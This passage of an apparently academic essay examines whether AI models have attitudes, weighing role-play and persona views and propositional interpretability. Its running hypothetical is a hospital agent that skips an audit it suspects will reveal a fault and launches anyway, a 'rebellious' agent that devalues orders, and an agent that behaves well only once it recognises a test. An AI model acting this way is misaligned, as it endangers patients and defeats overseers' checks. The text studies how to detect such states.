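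The argument from consistency is weak, because an average over many stories would give a single direction even if the individual cases varied. The argument from fixed computation is stronger but not decisive. A model's attention mechanism retrieves information from earlier text, and what it retrieves depends on the current activations, so a "desperate" state could change which parts of the text the model uses. Researchers could measure whether the model uses less of the text in that state.

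*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) suggests a different worry, that steering a model along a concept such as fear or shame may change its behaviour without the model having the emotion. Human writing already contains rich relations between such concepts, and a model needs them to predict text. Better evidence of an emotion would be a state that follows the system's own history and circumstances. For example, the hospital agent's "desperate" score should rise when its own launch is failing, and rise much less when it reads a story about someone else's failing launch.

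### The network, the persona or the conversation

If researchers found a state that made the hospital's agent avoid the audit, they would still have to decide what had the attitude. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed an influential distinction between the simulator, which is the model together with the procedure for sampling its output, and the characters it simulates. With a dialogue agent, they write, "it is role-play all the way down". On this view, an engineer who would rather not know about a fault is a character, and the simulator has no such wish. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan notes that this approach lets people use words made for humans with relatively little risk of being misled.

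The role-play view is harder to defend when the character can act in the world. Shanahan and colleagues concede that if an agent can send real emails, the distinction between acting for itself and playing the part of doing so looks "a little moot". The real effects are a good reason to guard against what the character does, but they don't by themselves give it attitudes, since storms have real effects too.

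Stability is a better reason to ascribe an attitude. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable and recognisable set of dispositions, interpretable as a character with fairly coherent beliefs and values, as opposed to a superficial role. An assistant playing Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, still refuses harmful requests, while a model that has taken on the character more deeply does not. If the hospital's agent avoided bad news in many kinds of work, whatever superficial role it had, "it is only playing" would explain very little. An interpretationist could then say that the persona did not want to know. *Functional Emotion Without Character* adds an argument from Boisseau (2024), who holds that imitation requires some behaviour of one's own to depart from. On this view, a model with no behaviour of its own isn't imitating a careless engineer either.

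Beckmann and Butlin consider several things that a mental state could belong to. A virtual instance is a model as it runs in a single conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. An instance-persona is the part of a conversation during which one persona is active. A model-persona is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a given persona wherever it appears. The table shows how many minds there would be on each view.

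| Owner of the attitude | One conversation in which the persona changes | Two conversations with the same model and persona |
|---|---|---|
| The model as a whole | One | One |
| The virtual instance | One | Two |
| The instance-persona | Two | Two |
| The model-persona | Two | One |

Gilg and colleagues' results count against attributing preferences to the model as a whole, because the same network favoured harmless answers under one persona and harmful ones under another. The researchers also looked for a fixed set of preferences beneath all the personas, which one might expect if a single agent were playing them all, and found no clear sign of one. The personas did share some of the machinery for representing preferences. A defender of the role-play view can accept this, since a simulator needs some way to track what each character likes. But the results also support the other side, because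 the persona's preference was an internal state that controlled which task Gemma did, not only something the persona wrote about itself.

This sharing may be limited to personas that come from a prompt. When the researchers trained Qwen to be sadistic, the Assistant's preference direction barely predicted the new persona's choices (correlation −0.10). Training may have given that persona a partly separate set of preferences, which would make it easier to treat the persona as having its own attitudes.

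An attitude might also belong to the conversation, since a model stores internal results for earlier tokens and uses them when it produces later ones. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious, and altered only the stored results for the model's own turns. When they asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered one called itself a language model every time. The transcript was the same in both cases, so the stored results must have helped to maintain the persona. They describe the experiment as preliminary.

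Suppose the hospital's agent notices a failed test while behaving as a diligent assistant, then shifts into the persona of an impatient engineer before it reaches the audit. On the virtual-instance view, one mind suspected a fault and later avoided learning about it. On the instance-persona view, the engineer inherited the suspicion from a different mind. Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that this second result is awkward, and compare the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed drastically after an iron rod went through his brain. Most people regard him as the same person before and after the accident. The virtual instance therefore seems the more natural owner of willful ignorance, while the model-persona, which can appear in many conversations, better suits a rebellious character.

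### Reading beliefs and desires from activations

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers aim to read whole propositional attitudes from a system's internal states. Detecting concepts is not enough, because if "audit", "reveals" and "fault" are all active in the hospital's agent, the agent may be representing either that the audit reveals a fault or that it does not. Detecting the proposition is not enough either, because the agent could believe it, want it to be true or merely suppose it while making a backup plan.

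Chalmers's long-term goal is thought logging, a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. One of his examples, which The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* reproduces, lists a chess player's goal of winning, its 0.8 confidence that a certain move will win, and its resulting goal of making that move. A log for the hospital's agent might contain these entries:

- Judgement (confidence 0.7): the audit reports a serious fault.
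- Goal: I do not learn whether the audit reports a serious fault.
- Action: I launch the program without opening the audit.

Chalmers also wants to log the reasons for an attitude or action, which would show whether this goal led the agent to skip the audit. He avoids the dispute about machine minds by using the term "generalised attitudes". Even a thermostat can have these, since it represents one temperature and aims at another. An accurate log would therefore not prove that the agent suspected anything in the ordinary sense.

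According to The Decoder's summary, Chalmers finds that each existing method captures only part of what such a log needs, and several are limited to states resembling beliefs. Gilg and colleagues' direction captures something closer to desire. But the score it gives a task doesn't show what the model favours about that task, so the direction could not supply the log's second entry by itself.

Friedman and Duede (2026) object in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that these readings are too fragile to identify attitudes. For example, believing a claim differs from accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. Given the same evidence, an engineer might accept that a program is faulty when patients' lives depend on it, but accept that it works when she runs a harmless demonstration, without changing what she believes. A probe that detects "the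 program is faulty" may not distinguish belief from acceptance. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the evidence and the stakes separately and see which one the system responds to.

Friedman and Duede raise a similar problem about intentions. When Claude plans to end a line of verse with one word, an alternative rhyme can still influence how it writes the line. The philosopher Williams took this as a sign that the plan lacks the commitment of a human intention. Friedman and Duede reply that sensible people also keep a plan B in mind, so the internal finding fits either reading. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. They recommend starting from behaviour and studying it while varying a model's training, prompts, tools and accumulated context.

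Other research also suggests that these measurements are fragile. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen and colleagues found that a model can represent a claim as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end. Steering along the same direction can also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. A probe that correctly detects suspicion when the hospital's agent begins work may therefore be wrong an hour later.

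The best reply is that researchers can take internal measurements in many contexts too. Gilg and colleagues varied personas, biographies and tasks, and checked the probe against the model's choices each time. Friedman and Duede do not reject such work, but they doubt that it will provide most of the explanation. Yet behaviour is also fragile, and they accept that good conduct in one context does not guarantee it in another. Two agents might open every audit during testing, one because it wants to know about faults and the other because it has recognised a test. Finding that difference inside the agents would give researchers a reason to expect different conduct after launch, but they would still need behavioural experiments to establish which internal state was which.

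### What each attitude would look like inside a model

Researchers could look for the suspicion and aversion involved in willful ignorance by using a preference direction to score two options, opening the audit and archiving it unread. Suppose opening it scores 3 and archiving it scores 1 when the deployment log is clean. If a failed test in the log lowers the score for opening to 0, although reading the audit takes no more effort, the prospect of bad news has made the audit less attractive. Artificially weakening the suspicion should then raise the score and make the agent more likely to open the file. If the agent just found audits tedious, the score for opening would be equally low whatever the log contained.

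Disinterest is harder to detect because it is partly a lack of concern, and a probe that finds no concern may have missed it. Researchers would have to show that the agent represents the harm to patients correctly, but that this doesn't affect how it evaluates the launch. They would also have to show that something else, such as points, does affect the evaluation. Otherwise the probe may not work, or the agent may not care about anything.

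A rebellious agent would have an internal state representing that the hospital claims a right to its obedience, and this state would lower the agent's evaluation of whatever the hospital ordered. The agent should therefore rate the same instruction lower as an order than as a suggestion, and strengthening the state should make the agent less obedient. Gilg and colleagues' contrarian persona does not fit this description, because its prompt told the model to avoid whatever most people would choose, which expresses a dislike of popular options rather than of authority.

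The apathy and "subversive" directions have the names closest to these attitudes. But a direction for a general trait does not show that a model left a file unopened because it suspected what was inside, or refused a task because it was ordered to do it. Gilg and colleagues' preference direction is a better starting point because, in Gemma at least, it controls choices. Researchers would still have to show that a suspicion or a claim to authority changes the preference score in the way the attitude requires.
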